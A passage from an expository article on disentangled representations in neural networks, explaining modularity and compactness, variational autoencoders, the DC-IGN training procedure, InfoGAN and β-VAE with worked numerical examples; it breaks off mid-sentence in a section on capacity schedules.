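# Disentangled representations as a route to interpretable neurons

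## What it means for one unit to stand for one attribute

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a series of lists of numbers, ending with an output. Any of these lists is a representation, or code, of the input, and each number in it is the activity of one unit. The individual numbers are usually hard for a person to interpret. In a disentangled representation, each number would make sense on its own. For example, one unit tracks the pose of a face and another tracks the direction of the light, and neither is affected by what the other tracks. The units of an entangled representation track mixtures of attributes. The idea is much older than the name, and Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trace it back at least to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

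### Factors of variation

The attributes are called factors of variation, meaning things that can change in the data while others stay fixed, such as the pose of a head, the position of a lamp or the shape of a chair. The pixels of an image do not correspond to these factors. Moving the lamp a little changes nearly every pixel, although only one fact about the scene has changed. *Representation Learning*, an influential review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), describes an image as the product of interactions among light sources, object shapes and surface materials. For instance, a shadow can look like the edge of an object.

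The same review notes that factors in the world tend to change independently of each other, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. This might help to undo the mixing. For example, a head may turn while the lamp stays in place and the face remains the same person's. In a good code, an ordinary change in the world should likewise alter only a few units. Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues, in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015), made this the design goal for the network of that name (DC-IGN).

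Disentangling differs from the older aim of invariance. A face recogniser that is invariant to lighting discards information about it. Bengio and colleagues preferred to keep as much information as is practical and separate it by factor, because a designer often cannot know in advance which factors a later task will need.

### Two codes for the same scene

One of the simplest scenes with anything to disentangle is a face that turns from side to side under a lamp that moves around it. Two numbers describe the scene, the pose p and the light direction l, both in degrees. Suppose two codes each have two units. Code A stores p in one unit and l in the other, while code B stores p + l in one and p − l in the other.

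| Scene | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Face at 30°, lamp at 10° | 30, 10 | 40, 20 |
| Face turns to 50°, lamp still at 10° | 50, 10 | 60, 40 |
| Face still at 30°, lamp moves to 30° | 30, 30 | 60, 0 |

Code B loses no information, since half the sum of its two units is p and half their difference is l. But its first unit is 60 in both of the lower rows, once because the face turned and once because the lamp moved, so we can't tell from that unit alone which of the two happened. Changing one unit of code B also changes both attributes, whereas in code A it changes only one. For example, raising code B's first unit from 40 to 60 while holding the second at 20 moves both the face and the lamp by ten degrees, to 40° and 20°.

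In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write that the field's key intuition is that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one element of the code. They add that no formal definition is widely accepted. Much of the disagreement arises because "one unit for one attribute" combines two requirements, and a code can meet either without the other.

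### Modularity and compactness

Modularity means that each unit carries only one factor, and compactness means that each factor is carried by only one unit. Code A has both properties and code B has neither. Two more codes for the same scene have just one each. Code C replaces the pose angle with its sine and cosine and keeps the light in a third unit, so it is modular but not compact. Code D is compact but not modular, because it packs both angles, in whole degrees, into a single number, 1000p + l, and leaves its second unit unused. The first scene in the table becomes 30,010 in code D.

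| Code | Contents of the units | Modular | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p; l | yes | yes |
| B | p + l; p − l | no | no |
| C | sin p; cos p; l | yes | no |
| D | 1000p + l; nothing | no | yes |

If a code has exactly as many units as factors and captures every factor, modularity implies compactness, because there is no spare unit for a factor to spread into. Compactness does not imply modularity even in this case, as code D shows. Codes usually have more units than factors, and then neither property implies the other.

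A failure of modularity makes a network harder to interpret than a failure of compactness does. Code C is not compact, but it only adds one unit to examine, and both units still encode only pose. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, argue that compactness should not be part of the definition of disentanglement, though they grant that it makes a code easier to interpret. Their example is an angle stored as a sine and cosine, as in code C. This keeps 359° and 1° close together, matching the nearly identical views, whereas a single unit that stores degrees puts them at opposite ends of its range. They also expect a network forced to use the smallest possible code to get stuck more often in training, because fewer solutions are available. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise treats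 modularity as the property that corresponds to disentanglement.

Ridgeway and Mozer name a third property, explicitness. A code is explicit if a simple operation, such as a weighted sum of its units, can recover each factor. Code B passes this test easily, which shows that a code can be explicit even when none of its units is interpretable on its own. Researchers have based several formal scores on these properties.

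### A unit, a group or a direction

Some factors need more than one number, however well the training goes. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of an object's position in space, whose three coordinates tend to change together. The orientation of a solid object is a harder case because the order of rotations matters. A book turned 90° about one axis and then 90° about another ends up oriented differently than if the turns were made in the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about the three axes are not independent factors, so no code can give each its own separate part. The best available option is a group of units that represents the whole orientation and nothing else.

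A factor can also correspond to a direction that combines several units. In code B, turning the face by one degree raises both units by one, and moving the lamp by one degree raises the first and lowers the second. On a graph with the two units as axes, pose runs along one diagonal and light along the other. The factors are fully separate, but neither lines up with a single unit.

Whether that counts as disentangled depends on the definition. Higgins and colleagues' definition requires the space of codes to split into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of change in the world, and they state that these subspaces need not line up with the axes. On a strict reading, code B qualifies. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the definition agrees with the field on modularity, because no unit of code B is modular. The definition suits their purpose of describing how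 a code transforms when the world does, but it is too permissive for judging whether single units are readable.

An attribute is easier to find when a single unit represents it. In a code of 200 units, a person can vary each unit in turn and see what changes. If pose instead lies along one of the code's infinitely many other directions, finding it requires someone to suspect that pose is encoded and, usually, to collect examples with known poses. Ridgeway and Mozer note that researchers working on disentangling tacitly treat reading an attribute from one axis as simpler than reading it from a weighted sum of all the units. That ranking makes sense for a human reader, even if both are easy for a computer.

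### Autoencoders and the variational autoencoder

Most attempts to learn such codes start from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder reduces an image of many thousands of pixels to a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code alone. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, and it needs no labels. Each number in the short code is a latent unit. (Kulkarni and colleagues call these neurons, a word better kept for the hidden units of networks in general.)

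An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs accurately even when its latent units are hard to interpret. Suppose code A stores pose and light in separate units, while code B stores their sum in one unit and their difference in the other. A decoder given B can recover pose and light in its first layer, by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two units, and then proceed as it would with A. Training on reconstruction error alone therefore does not favor A over B.

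Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, added noise and a restraint on the code, and the result is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Write x for the image and z for its code, with J latent units z₁ to z_J. For each latent unit j the encoder produces two numbers, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The training procedure then draws a random number εⱼ from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets

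zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ.

The encoder supplies a small cloud of possible codes for each image, and the decoder has to work from a random point in it. The formula keeps the randomness in a separate term, εⱼ, because training calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and it cannot carry that calculation back through a random draw. The mean and the standard deviation then enter by ordinary arithmetic, which the calculation can pass through.

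The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, has two terms:

loss(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

In the first term, p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the code z, and E is the average over random draws of z. The term is small when that probability is high, so it measures reconstruction error. For black-and-white images, it adds up a penalty for every pixel whose actual value had a low probability under the decoder.

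The second term concerns the code. Here q(z | x) is the cloud that the encoder produces for x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution chosen before training, in which every latent unit is an independent standard normal variable. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. With these choices it has an exact formula, in which log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the J latent units:

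KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² ).

A latent unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but its value is pure noise and carries no information about the image. A unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8. Training therefore favors encoding information in a unit only if it improves the reconstruction by at least as much as it increases the KL term. The term also keeps the codes compatible with the prior, which, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, allows a VAE to generate sensible new images from codes drawn at random.

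The loss also has a statistical justification. Its negative is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the image x, which takes too much computation to calculate directly. The gap between the bound and log p(x) is exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes and the true distribution of codes that could have produced x. Kingma and Welling (2019) call this "two for one" in their later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, because raising the bound improves both the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as an approximation to the true distribution of codes.

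Locatello and colleagues note that researchers usually drop the noise after training and use the means μⱼ as the representation. Neither term of the loss includes pose, light or any other factor. If a latent unit of a VAE comes to follow one of these factors, the cause must be the data, the design of the networks, something the researchers added, or a side effect of the noise and the prior.

### What readable units would be good for

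When one unit stands for one attribute, the most direct use is to read that unit's value, which shows how the network has registered, for example, the pose of a face. Changing the value can also edit an image. Kulkarni and colleagues changed the latent unit assigned to light, left the other 199 alone, and had the decoder draw the same face under new lighting. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that such a code also helps later learning, because a new task that depends on one or two factors becomes much easier to learn when only a few elements of the code matter to it.

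Disentangled codes are attractive for safety because they make a system easier to check. Suppose a driver-monitoring system computes an alertness score from the two-unit code, as a times the first unit plus b times the second, and the score should depend on head pose (p) but not on lighting (l). With code A, an inspector can confirm this by checking that b is zero. With code B, the score is (a + b)p + (a − b)l, so it ignores lighting only when a equals b. Neither weight alone shows whether this holds, and the inspector can interpret the comparison only by knowing how each unit combines pose and lighting. With hundreds of units combined in unknown ways, inspecting them one at a time reveals very little.

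Such a check is reliable only if the unit's label is accurate, which requires modularity. If the "light" unit also responds to skin tone, a zero weight on it proves less than it seems to, and a nonzero weight may mean that the model is using skin tone.

All of this concerns latent units, which are few in number and form a bottleneck that carries all of the decoder's input. Researchers have often trained them with interpretability in mind. The neurons inside an image classifier or a language model are steps in a computation trained for another purpose, and the usual objective does not reward them for being interpretable. Some are interpretable anyway, while others respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Success with latent units is therefore weak evidence about these neurons.

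The evidence on latent units comes from demonstrations on images such as rendered faces and chairs, comparisons of thousands of trained models, proofs about what data can determine, and tests of whether separated units help people or help with later tasks. The evidence on networks not trained to separate attributes comes from recordings in animal brains and from the neurons of image and language models.

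## The deep convolutional inverse graphics network

A graphics program takes a description of a scene, including its shapes, positions, materials, lights and camera, and computes a picture from it. Inverse graphics works backwards, from the picture to the description. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) traces this goal to Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on the "blocks world" of simple solid shapes.

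The description that a graphics program takes as input is already disentangled, because people designed it for their own use. The angle of the lamp and the angle of the head are separate settings, and an artist can change either alone. Whitney (2016), one of DC-IGN's two lead authors, argues in the master's thesis *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* that such descriptions are the most interpretable way anyone has designed to express scenes. If a network could learn to produce them from images, each of its latent units would have a meaning that people already understand.

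### Earlier ways of running graphics backwards

One approach keeps an ordinary renderer, the part of a graphics program that draws, and searches for the scene that best explains the image. Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, did this with short programs that generate random scenes. Write S for the scene and I for the image. By Bayes' rule,

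P(S | I) ∝ P(S) · P(I | S),

so a scene is a good explanation if it was plausible beforehand and its rendering resembles the image. The search changes one variable at a time, such as the identity of a letter, by drawing a new value from the prior P(S). It renders the altered scene S′ and accepts the change with probability min(1, P(I | S′) / P(I | S)). This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The general rule also contains the priors, but they cancel here because the new value comes from the prior.

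The method detected 70.6% of the characters in a test on more than 40 CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. Tesseract, a general text-recognition system, detected 37.7%. The search tended to get stuck on wrong answers when the renderer drew only sharp letters. It became much more reliable once the program could also vary how blurred the letters were. The result is readable because a person chose the variables, but a person also has to write the scene program, and every new image needs a new search.

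Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, had already shown how a network could learn both directions, from image to position and from position to image. Their network is made of capsules, small groups of units that each output the position (x, y) of a visual feature and the probability that the feature is present. It trains on pairs of images showing a handwritten digit and the same digit shifted by up to two pixels each way. The network also receives the size of the shift, Δx and Δy. Each capsule adds the shift to its position outputs and draws its feature from the sums. If a capsule outputs x = 4 and the shift is +2, it draws from the value 6, and the drawing fits the shifted digit only if 4 described the feature's original position. The output x therefore comes to represent position without any position labels.

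The method works for any property that an experimenter can change by a known amount. Hinton and colleagues replaced x and y with a 3 × 3 matrix and predicted how cars would look from new viewpoints. They suggested that a capsule could also learn the direction of the light, as two numbers.

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted a general-purpose network on both sides and weaker information about the images.

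| Method | Renderer | Information beyond the images |
|---|---|---|
| Mansinghka and colleagues | hand-written | the scene's variables and their priors |
| Hinton and colleagues | learned, with a built-in step that applies the transformation | the exact transformation between two images |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | learned | which factor changes within a batch |

### The network

DC-IGN is a variational autoencoder built from convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes how strongly each patch matches it. The input is a grayscale image of 150 × 150 pixels, or 22,500 numbers. The encoder has three layers, with 96, 64 and 32 filters, each 5 × 5. After each layer, a pooling step shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each small block. From the 7,200 numbers that remain, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for each of 200 latent units.

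The decoder reverses the process. It enlarges its maps by copying each value into a block of neighbors, then applies convolutions to turn the blocks into detail, this time with 32, 64 and 96 filters of 7 × 7. It has no built-in geometry or model of how surfaces reflect light, so it has to learn whatever it needs of either.

For faces, Kulkarni and colleagues reserved the latent units in advance:

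| Latent units | Factor |
|---|---|
| z₁ | azimuth of the face (turning left or right) |
| z₂ | elevation of the face relative to the camera (nodding) |
| z₃ | azimuth of the light |
| z₄ to z₂₀₀ | everything else, such as identity, shape, texture and expression |

The paper calls the factors in the top three rows extrinsic and everything in the last row intrinsic. The 197 intrinsic units encode the intrinsic factors jointly, and nothing in the training separates shape from expression. The design is therefore meant to make only three factors readable from single units.

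### How training ties a factor to a unit

The network's structure is the same for z₁ and z₃. Their different roles come entirely from the batches, the small sets of images the network trains on. Only one factor changes in each batch: a face turns under a fixed light, the light moves around a still face, or different faces appear in the same pose and light. Each round of training has eight steps.

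1. Pick a factor at random. The latent unit reserved for it is active in this round, and all the others are inactive. (For the intrinsic properties, all 197 units are active.)
2. Pick a batch in which only that factor changes.
3. Run each image through the encoder and store its code.
4. Average the codes over the batch, unit by unit.
5. In every image's code, replace the value of each inactive unit with that unit's batch average. Kulkarni and colleagues call this clamping.
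6. Decode the images, measure the error, and calculate backwards through the decoder how the error would change with each latent unit. These rates of change are the gradients.
7. Leave the active unit's gradient alone. For each inactive unit, discard the gradient and substitute the difference between the unit's value and its batch average.
8. Carry the modified gradients back through the encoder.

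In an azimuth batch, clamping gives the decoder codes that differ only in z₁, but the decoder must produce a different view from each. It can reduce its error only by drawing different azimuths for different values of z₁. The encoder, in turn, can reduce the error only by assigning different values of z₁ to different views.

The substituted gradient acts on the encoder, and Kulkarni and colleagues call it invariance targeting. For image k in a batch of n, let zᵢᵏ be the value of inactive unit i and mᵢ its batch average. The substitute is

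gᵢᵏ = (1/100) · (zᵢᵏ − mᵢ).

Without the factor 1/100, this is the gradient of ½ Σₖ (zᵢᵏ − mᵢ)², half the total squared distance from the average, so training with it pulls the unit's values together without favoring any particular common value. Kulkarni and colleagues found that this pull had to be far weaker than the reconstruction signal to avoid overwhelming it, and that 1/100 worked well.

Together, the two devices enforce both properties combined in "one unit for one attribute". In azimuth batches, the pull drives azimuth out of every unit except z₁, which gives compactness. In all other batches, it drives everything except azimuth out of z₁, which gives modularity. The intrinsic batches also pull together the z₁ values of different people in the same pose. Without this, z₁ = 2 could mean 20° for one face and 35° for another, because each azimuth batch shows only one person.

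After extensive testing, Kulkarni and colleagues settled on a ratio of about 1:1:1:10 for azimuth, elevation, light and intrinsic batches. They explain that the intrinsic part has many more units and needs more training. The discarded gradients probably also increase the training it needs, because the 197 intrinsic units receive a reconstruction signal only in their own batches.

### One batch in numbers

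This example uses three images of one face under one lamp, with the head turned by 10°, 20° and 40°. The numbers below are invented, z₄ represents all 197 intrinsic units, and the example leaves out the VAE's noise. Each cell lists z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ in that order.

| Head angle | Encoder's output | Decoder's input after clamping | Gradient returned to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2, 1.0, −0.5, 2.0 | 0.2, 1.3, −0.4, 2.2 | 0.8, −0.003, −0.001, −0.002 |
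| 20° | 0.5, 1.3, −0.5, 2.6 | 0.5, 1.3, −0.4, 2.2 | 0.1, 0, −0.001, 0.004 |
| 40° | 1.1, 1.6, −0.2, 2.0 | 1.1, 1.3, −0.4, 2.2 | −0.6, 0.003, 0.002, −0.002 |

This encoder is still entangled. Its elevation unit z₂ rises from 1.0 to 1.6 as the head turns, although the elevation never changes. An ordinary VAE could stay entangled, since its decoder could use z₂ as extra information about the azimuth. Clamping immediately removes that information by replacing all three z₂ values with their average, 1.3.

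Training moves each value against its gradient. For z₁, the gradients come from the decoder. They lower the value for the 10° view and raise it for the 40° view, which makes the views easier to tell apart. For z₂, the gradients are the differences from 1.3 (−0.3, 0 and 0.3) divided by 100. They slightly raise the 10° value and lower the 40° value. Over many batches, z₂ stops responding to azimuth.

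The procedure uses only the fact that azimuth alone varies among the images in a batch. The images have no labels such as "20°", and their order does not matter. For this reason, *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, classes the method as semi-supervised, though "weakly supervised" is more exact. Later proofs addressed whether grouping images in this way guarantees separate units.

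### Faces and chairs

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the face network on about 12,000 batches of 20 images, or about 240,000 images in total, which they generated from a statistical 3D model of human faces. If the 1:1:1:10 ratio held throughout, each of the three extrinsic factors had about 920 batches, and the intrinsic factors together had about 9,200.

Given one image of an unfamiliar face, the network could redraw it under new conditions. Changing z₃ alone altered the lighting, and changing z₁ or z₂ alone made the face turn or nod. In the preprint, Kulkarni and colleagues swept the azimuth and elevation units from −15 to 15, a strangely wide range for a VAE. If the prior was the usual standard normal, values near 15 are about fifteen standard deviations from the mean, and an encoded mean of 15 adds more than 112 to the loss. The prior seems to have constrained these units very little,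 which fits the view that the batches, rather than the VAE's loss, separated the factors.

They also tested the encoder by plotting its inferred value for each extrinsic factor against the true value, for a random subset of test images. The inferred values broadly followed the true ones, except that the azimuth unit jumped at 0°, where the face looks straight ahead. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the encoder had learned a "switch node" that handles the left and right sides separately, and Whitney connects this with the mirror symmetry of faces. The jump makes the unit harder to use, though no less modular. If a system monitored a driver's head pose through such a unit, the reading would jump whenever the driver looked straight at the road.

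The chair experiment used 1,357 computer models of chairs, including office and wicker chairs. Each model appeared in 60 poses, with 30 angles around the chair at each of two elevations. The network was trained on about 1,200 models and tested on about 150 others, so no view of a test chair appeared in training. This time only azimuth had its own unit, and the other 199 units together represented everything else, including elevation.

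On the test chairs, the mean squared reconstruction error was 2.77 × 10⁻⁴ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical error of about 1.7% of the range from black to white. However, accurate reconstruction is not evidence of disentanglement. The relevant test is rotating the chairs, and the results were uneven. The network turned some chairs smoothly through many intermediate angles, but for others it produced only a few distinct views, which Kulkarni and colleagues compare to "keyframes". It also had to infer hidden parts, and in one case it added arms to a chair whose input view did not show whether it had any.

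### How strong the evidence is

Whitney writes that the decoder's ability to act as a 3D renderer is "proof" that the representation is disentangled. This is good evidence about the decoder: if changing z₃ changes only the lighting in the picture, the decoder uses z₃ as a lighting control. But reading the unit relies on the encoder, where z₃ must also be modular. The plots of inferred against true values do not settle this, because they show how well each unit follows its own factor. There is no measurement of how much each unit follows the other factors, although the training procedure was designed to suppress this.

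The comparison with an ordinary VAE is even weaker. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a baseline with the same architecture but without their procedure. To choose an azimuth unit from the baseline's 200 units, they fed it a batch in which only azimuth changed and took the unit with the highest variance. They then varied this unit and the DC-IGN's azimuth unit and showed the resulting faces side by side. Only the DC-IGN's faces turned properly, and from this they conclude that explicit disentanglement is "critical" for drawing new views.

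The baseline was unlikely to do well in this test. If it spread azimuth over many units, as an entangled network would, changing any one of them could not turn the head cleanly. For example, if one unit held the sum of pose and light and another held the difference, turning the head would change both equally, so variance would give no reason to choose one over the other. A fairer test would have used a few faces with known angles to find the direction in the baseline's code that best follows azimuth, then changed the code along that direction. The baseline might then have rotated the faces well. The comparison was also made by eye, with no error figure for the redrawn views. It supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated, which is that DC-IGN's procedure puts azimuth where a person can find it and ordinary training does not.

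All the training images were rendered from computer models. This matters more here than in most of machine learning because the method needs batches in which exactly one factor changes. A renderer can produce these easily, whereas in photographs the expression shifts when the head turns, and shadows move when the person moves. There is a little evidence beyond rendered images. The paper's code repository includes a video of a single face photograph under moving light, made by varying the light unit.

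The authors also chose the factors. DC-IGN learned units for azimuth, elevation and light because three kinds of batch isolated them, and it could not have found a factor nobody had thought to isolate. Higgins and colleagues list it among the methods that need to know the factors in advance, a requirement they call unrealistic in most real settings. The experiments therefore show that training can force an attribute into a chosen unit, but not whether such units appear without forcing. Methods that use no grouping address that question more directly. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method and used DC-IGN as a baseline to beat.

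### A circle does not fit on a line

The chairs also raise a problem that better training cannot solve, because they turn through a full circle while a single latent unit has a value that is a point on a line. The following argument is an inference from elementary mathematics that Kulkarni and colleagues do not discuss.

Let f(θ) be the unit's value when the chair stands at angle θ, and suppose that f changes continuously. Define

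g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

After half a turn, g has the same size but the opposite sign, so if the unit's value changes continuously, g must equal zero at some angle in between. At that angle, the unit has the same value for the chair and for the chair turned back to front. A single unit must therefore either repeat values or jump. In an actual encoder, every operation is continuous, so the jump is only a very steep slope, along which the unit repeats values it already has at other angles.

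A demonstration with the decoder can hide the problem. The decoder can easily map a line to a circle, turning the chair once around as the unit sweeps from one end of its range to the other. The problem appears only in the encoder, when someone tries to read the angle from an image. The argument also does not account for every odd result. It applies to all chairs, so it cannot explain why only some of them showed keyframes. A face that turns from one profile to the other covers an arc, which fits on a line, so the jump at 0° must have another cause.

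Storing the angle as a sine and a cosine in two units solves the problem, at the cost of compactness. DC-IGN could accommodate this easily, since its procedure already lets a group of units be active together. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry-based definition of disentanglement explains why the cost is worth paying. It starts from a group G of transformations of the world, meaning changes that one can combine and undo, and supposes that G splits into independent parts G₁, …, Gₙ, such as turning the chair and changing its color. Let f now be the map from a state of the world, w, to its code. The code is disentangled if it meets three conditions:

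- every transformation g has a counterpart that acts on codes;
- changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w);
- the space of codes splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and each Gᵢ changes only its own Zᵢ.

The definition sets no limit on how many units each part may have. A stricter version, linear disentanglement, requires every counterpart to be a matrix, which rules out using a single unit for the chairs. The 30 angles are spaced 12° apart, and a linear change to one number multiplies it by some constant r. After 30 steps the chair is back where it began, so r³⁰ = 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1. One unit could then take at most two values for 30 different views. Two units are enough, because a matrix can rotate the point (cos θ, sin θ) by exactly 12°.

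Higgins and colleagues met the same difficulty with a small grid world in which an object that leaves at one edge returns at the opposite one, and its color cycles in a similar way. A later relative of the VAE, trained on images of this world, learned one unit each for horizontal position, vertical position and color. The units separated these factors well but lost the "cyclical nature" of the movements. Higgins and colleagues also worked out a linear solution by hand, which uses six real numbers for the three factors.

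The definition describes a good code only for a split of G that someone has already chosen. The same group may also split into parts that mix color with position. Higgins and colleagues hope that an agent could find the natural split by acting on the world and watching what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) presents such interaction as a requirement in its title. In DC-IGN, the researchers choose the split when they sort images into batches. Their choice of azimuth and elevation is legitimate, even though rotations in three dimensions do not split by axis, because a renderer applies the two angles in a fixed order and each can then change without altering the other.

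### Inverse graphics in 2026

Kulkarni and colleagues also noted in their preprint that the code is limited to a fixed list of continuous numbers, whereas real scenes contain an unknown number of objects that come and go. A program avoids this limit because it can add an object in one line or repeat one in a loop. *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (2017) used programs to represent simple diagrams. Its method first used a learned search to find the lines, rectangles and arrows in a drawing, then looked for a short program that would produce them, with loops and symmetries where they fit.

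By 2026 general-purpose models that handle both images and text were writing such programs directly, usually for Blender, a free 3D graphics package. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) rebuilds a scene from a single image by refining its geometry, materials, composition and lighting in stages, with a check at each one. The agent in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* repeatedly writes code, renders the result, compares it with the image and revises the code. The paper's reasons for this approach are that methods that adjust a scene by following gradients get trapped in poor solutions, and that even strong models seldom reconstruct a complex scene accurately in one attempt.

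In *4DCodeBench*, Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026) measured how far this approach has come. (Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote this paper and the DC-IGN and CAPTCHA papers.) They tested 18 models on 200 short videos, half real and half simulated, of things such as collisions, cloth and flowing liquids. Each model had to write a program that rebuilds the scene in 3D and renders it over time. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.91 out of 1 on appearance and static geometry but 0.67 on motion. Across all models, 67% of the solutions described motion with explicit formulas, and only 29% simulated the physics with custom code or Blender's own tools. Shen and colleagues note that a program that prescribes an object's path can score well without capturing the physical mechanism behind the motion.

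These programs have a lamp angle that a person can find, read and change without affecting anything else, which is what DC-IGN was designed to achieve. This comes from the graphics language, which already has a setting for the lamp, not from the internal representation of the network that writes the program. A model can set the lamp correctly in Blender without having a single neuron that represents it.

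## Training objectives that use no labels

DC-IGN could separate pose from light because each of its training batches varied only one factor, but few real image collections are sorted this way. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tried to get separate units from unsorted images by changing only the loss. They chose a statistical property that a disentangled code should have, rewarded the network for it, and checked whether individual units each tracked one factor.

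### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, built on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has no encoder. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other on

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Nothing in V discourages the generator from using its input numbers in a thoroughly mixed way.

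InfoGAN splits the input into noise z and a short code c, and adds a reward for the mutual information between the code and the image. This is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c)),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The exact value depends on the true distribution of codes behind each image, which nobody can calculate. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a further network, Q, to guess the code from the image. Its success gives a lower bound,

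L = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c)),

where x is now a generated image. The full objective is V(D, G) − λL, which G and Q minimize and D maximizes. A code with no visible effect is impossible to guess, so the generator can do well only if the code shows in the picture.

Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on handwritten digits with one ten-category code and two continuous codes. The ten categories largely matched the ten digits, and using them as labels gave an error rate of only 5%. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. On the rendered faces that DC-IGN had used, InfoGAN learned codes for azimuth, elevation and lighting, as well as the width of the face, which nobody had isolated for DC-IGN. On the chairs, it learned codes for rotation and width.

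InfoGAN was trained without labels, but Chen and colleagues used their knowledge of the factors to choose which results to show. For each factor of the faces and chairs, they displayed whichever of five runs most resembled DC-IGN's result. They also tuned the settings separately for each factor, giving the continuous code a weight λ of 10 for chair rotation and 0.05 for chair width. The pictures therefore show that InfoGAN can learn each of these factors, but not that a single network learns them all.

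InfoGAN does not reconstruct input images, so it does not trade reconstruction accuracy for disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues say that it instead suffers from unstable training and produces less varied images.

### β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues went back to the VAE in 2017 and changed one number in its loss:

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ), with β > 1.

At β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE objective. At β = 4, the penalty for the same amount of information in the code is four times as large. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that a tight limit on information favors the most efficient code, which would represent independent factors in separate units. Their evidence for this was experimental.

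Much of that evidence consists of latent traversals. To make one, a researcher encodes an image, moves one latent unit through a range such as −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step. A single β-VAE trained on images of chairs had units for azimuth, width and leg style. Its decoder could also draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training data. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, β-VAE had units for skin color and image saturation, and one that ran from elderly man to younger woman. An ordinary VAE mixed azimuth with emotion and gender on the same photographs. InfoGAN did better than β-VAE on some factors, such as sunglasses.

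To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues made a dataset now known as dSprites. It contains 737,280 small black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes (heart, oval, square), 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. They score a model by how accurately a simple classifier can tell, from the model's codes for pairs of images, which factor the two images in each pair share.

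| Method | Score on dSprites |
|---|---|
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE | 61.6% |
| VAE before any training | 44.1% |

β-VAE matched DC-IGN on this score without being given the grouping. It also used two units to represent rotation, and they appear to encode the cosine and sine of the angle, as a full circle requires.

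The reported scores are less reliable than they look. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They say they did this because a few runs had diverged, but discarding half of the scores removes much more than a few failures, and the reported spread of 0.1 points describes only the better half. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) also shows a flaw in the metric itself. Its example is a β-VAE that ignores rotation but still scores 100%, because the classifier can identify the last factor by elimination.

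A high β also blurs the reconstructions, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear from the code. If β is too high, the code has too little capacity left to represent every factor and becomes entangled again. Higgins and colleagues chose β with their score, which needs some labels, or by looking at traversals. Their CelebA model used a β of 250, their face model 20 and their chair model 5.

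### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, studied what a network encodes when it can transmit only a little information. They fed a decoder the true dSprites factors through noisy channels and slowly raised the total information allowed, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the channels carried only horizontal and vertical position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place increases the reconstruction error more than any other mistake. They began to carry size at about 6 nats. Shape was recognizable in the reconstructions by about 15 nats, and rotation by about 24.

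This suggested a schedule. In the revised loss,

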